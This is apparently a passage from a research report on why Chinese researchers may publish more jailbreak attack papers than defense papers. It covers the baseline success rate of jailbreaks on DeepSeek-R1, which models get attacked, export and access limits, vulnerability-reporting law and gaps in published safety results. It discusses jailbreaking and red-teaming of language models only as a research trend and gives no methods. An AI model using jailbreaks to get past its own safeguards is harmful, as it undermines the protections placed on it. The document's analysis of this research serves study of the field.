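A model that is easy to break can be a poor subject for an attack paper because a new method has little room to produce an impressive result. If a common jailbreak already works on 94% of requests, a new method can raise the success rate by at most six percentage points. On a model where the same jailbreak works on 8% of requests, a new method could raise it by up to 92 points.

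Researchers can show a larger improvement from a defense if attacks initially succeed 94% of the time than if they succeed 8% of the time. Weak models could therefore encourage defense papers as much as attack papers.

However, a student in a hurry may care more about a high success rate than a large improvement. On English requests to R1, even a useless attack could score about 62%, the success rate without any jailbreak. Reviewers don't always ask for this baseline, which would show that the attack added nothing.

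Open weights also help defenders, because outside researchers can retrain the model as well as attack it. UK AISI notes that some safety research needs access to a model's weights. Strong domestic open-weight models could therefore lower the attack-to-defense ratio in Chinese research, if they affect it at all, by making more defenses possible.

### Which models Chinese researchers attack

Nobody appears to have counted how often Chinese attack papers target Chinese and Western models. The few examples available point in different directions:

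| Researchers | Models tested | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Beihang University, 360 and others | Nine Chinese, one Western | Benchmark |
| China Unicom | DeepSeek models | Safety evaluation |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | About 20, both Chinese and Western | Safety evaluation |
| Tsinghua University and RealAI | Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V | Attack |
| Peking University | DeepSeek-R1 | Attack |

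The first row is the study by Ying and colleagues, whose only Western target was an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The researchers set out to study DeepSeek and compare it mainly with other Chinese models, so the imbalance between Chinese and Western targets isn't surprising. The second row is *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025). It comes from China Unicom, a telecommunications company, so it would not count toward the university total. The third row comes from a state laboratory and is described in the newsletter Import AI.

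The last two examples, described earlier, are the only attacks in the table. One targeted American models and the other a Chinese one. Two papers are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that Chinese universities don't only attack Chinese models.

A proper count would record whether each attack paper from Chinese and Western universities tested Chinese models, Western models or both. A high share of Chinese targets in Chinese papers would mean little if Western papers had the same share. The count should also compare papers from before and after January 2025, when R1 made DeepSeek internationally known.

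Even a strong preference for attacking Chinese models would not show that these models lead researchers to publish more attacks. A researcher might attack Qwen instead of Llama, which would leave the number of attack papers unchanged. The ratio of attacks to defenses would change only if the Chinese models led researchers to write additional attack papers or to write attacks in place of defenses.

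In the earlier invented example, China published 120 attacks and 60 defenses, and the West published 110 and 70. With the same 60 defenses, China would match the West's ratio if it had published about 94 attacks. Domestic models could therefore explain the whole difference only if about 26 of the 120 Chinese attack papers, or more than a fifth, would not have been written without those models. The number would have to be higher if the same models also led to extra attack papers in the West.

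China's preference for robustness research is also older than today's Chinese chat models, so the models can't have created it, though they might have changed the balance between attacks and defenses since then.

### Access to Western and Chinese models

Chinese researchers have less access to the leading American models. OpenAI began blocking API access from mainland China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic, which already excluded China from its services, extended its restrictions to companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. These limits could push Chinese researchers to target domestic models.

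But access restrictions don't completely keep Chinese researchers from using American models. Ying and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o as one of their judges, though one of the researchers works in Singapore, which may have made access easier. Chinese groups can also download open-weight American models, such as Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and attack them without using an American company's servers.

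Western researchers don't have the same difficulty with Chinese models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that developers around the world widely use Alibaba's Qwen models, and that Baidu has also begun to release some of its main models openly. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The models can also be cheap to query. UK AISI estimates that a long hacking test cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

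Chinese and Western researchers can attack the same Chinese models, so ease of attack alone cannot explain a difference between the two groups. The English results for R1 even suggest that it was an easier target for researchers who wrote in English. Access could still matter if Chinese researchers had fewer other models to choose from, but this would mainly affect which models they attacked rather than how many attacks they wrote per defense.

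Familiarity may matter more than access. Chinese researchers know the language, the local rules and the subjects that Chinese companies train their models to avoid, so they may notice weaknesses that others miss. This knowledge also helps them build Chinese-language defenses and test sets.

China may restrict some exports of AI technology. An October 2026 headline in Concordia AI's newsletter describes new Chinese export controls as "not the end of open weight", so foreign researchers will probably still have Chinese models to test.

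### Reasons not to attack a domestic model

Chinese law gives researchers some reason for caution. Rules on software vulnerabilities that took effect in September 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers generally may not publish details of a flaw before a fix is available. They also may not give undisclosed details to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker.

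It is unclear how far these rules apply to jailbreaks. A flaw in the software that runs an AI agent is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, but a model answering a forbidden question may not be. If the rules apply, a researcher might hesitate to submit an attack to a foreign conference before the flaw is fixed, since the reviewers would see the details.

The effect on the attack-to-defense ratio would depend on what the researcher did next. A researcher who waited for a fix would publish the attack paper later, but a count covering several years would still include it. Abandoning the project would lower the ratio. A researcher might also help fix the problem and write about the fix, which could turn an attack paper into a mixed or defense paper.

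Chinese companies have their own reporting duties. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* covers an assessment of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the risks of advanced technology. The institute gave the Chinese companies D grades overall but praised China's binding rules on incident reporting. Those rules may alert the government to problems, but they don't require anyone to publish a paper.

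Embarrassing a domestic company could also hurt a university group, which may depend on companies for computing power, research funding or jobs for its students. The group may even know the company's founders. According to CAISI, researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, so a Tsinghua group that published an attack on GLM could be criticizing former colleagues. The anonymous results in CAICT's report also suggest that naming companies can be sensitive.

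Still, some Chinese researchers do criticize Chinese models by name. Ying and colleagues published results for models from five companies and wrote that DeepSeek's low-cost training may have neglected safety. China Unicom's researchers also criticized DeepSeek. These papers show that public criticism is possible, but not how many researchers decided against it. If the pressure to avoid such criticism is strong, Chinese groups should publish fewer attacks on Chinese models, which is the opposite of what the easy-target explanation predicts.

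### Do unpublished safety results invite outside tests?

Chinese companies publish few safety results for their models, leaving many that outside researchers could produce. The American research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to The Indian Express, only 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch.

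SemiAnalysis counted test results in areas such as harmful output, privacy and resistance to jailbreaks, but not general statements that a company had tested a model. The companies may have run many tests privately. The report gives no comparable figure for American companies, so it doesn't show that Chinese ones publish less. Leading American developers publish safety reports for some of their major models, but a fair comparison would also have to include all their smaller releases.

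The method makes a low percentage more likely. The Arabic-language news site Arab 48 explains that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to that model's other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in ten versions and published a detailed safety report only on the largest, its most important model, would score 10%. SemiAnalysis therefore warns against using the percentages to rank companies by safety.

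The gap in published results may still attract outside testers, because the first results for a popular model are new information. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, agent security or safeguards, and CAISI tested all three. Ying and colleagues likewise say they wanted to fill a gap in earlier tests, which had covered only some DeepSeek models or limited situations.

These examples also show why the gap may have little effect on the attack-to-defense ratio. Two of the organizations that tested GLM-5.2 are government bodies in the United States and Britain, so neither belongs in a count of university papers. The study by Ying and colleagues comes partly from Chinese universities, but it is a benchmark paper, so it would not change the ratio either.
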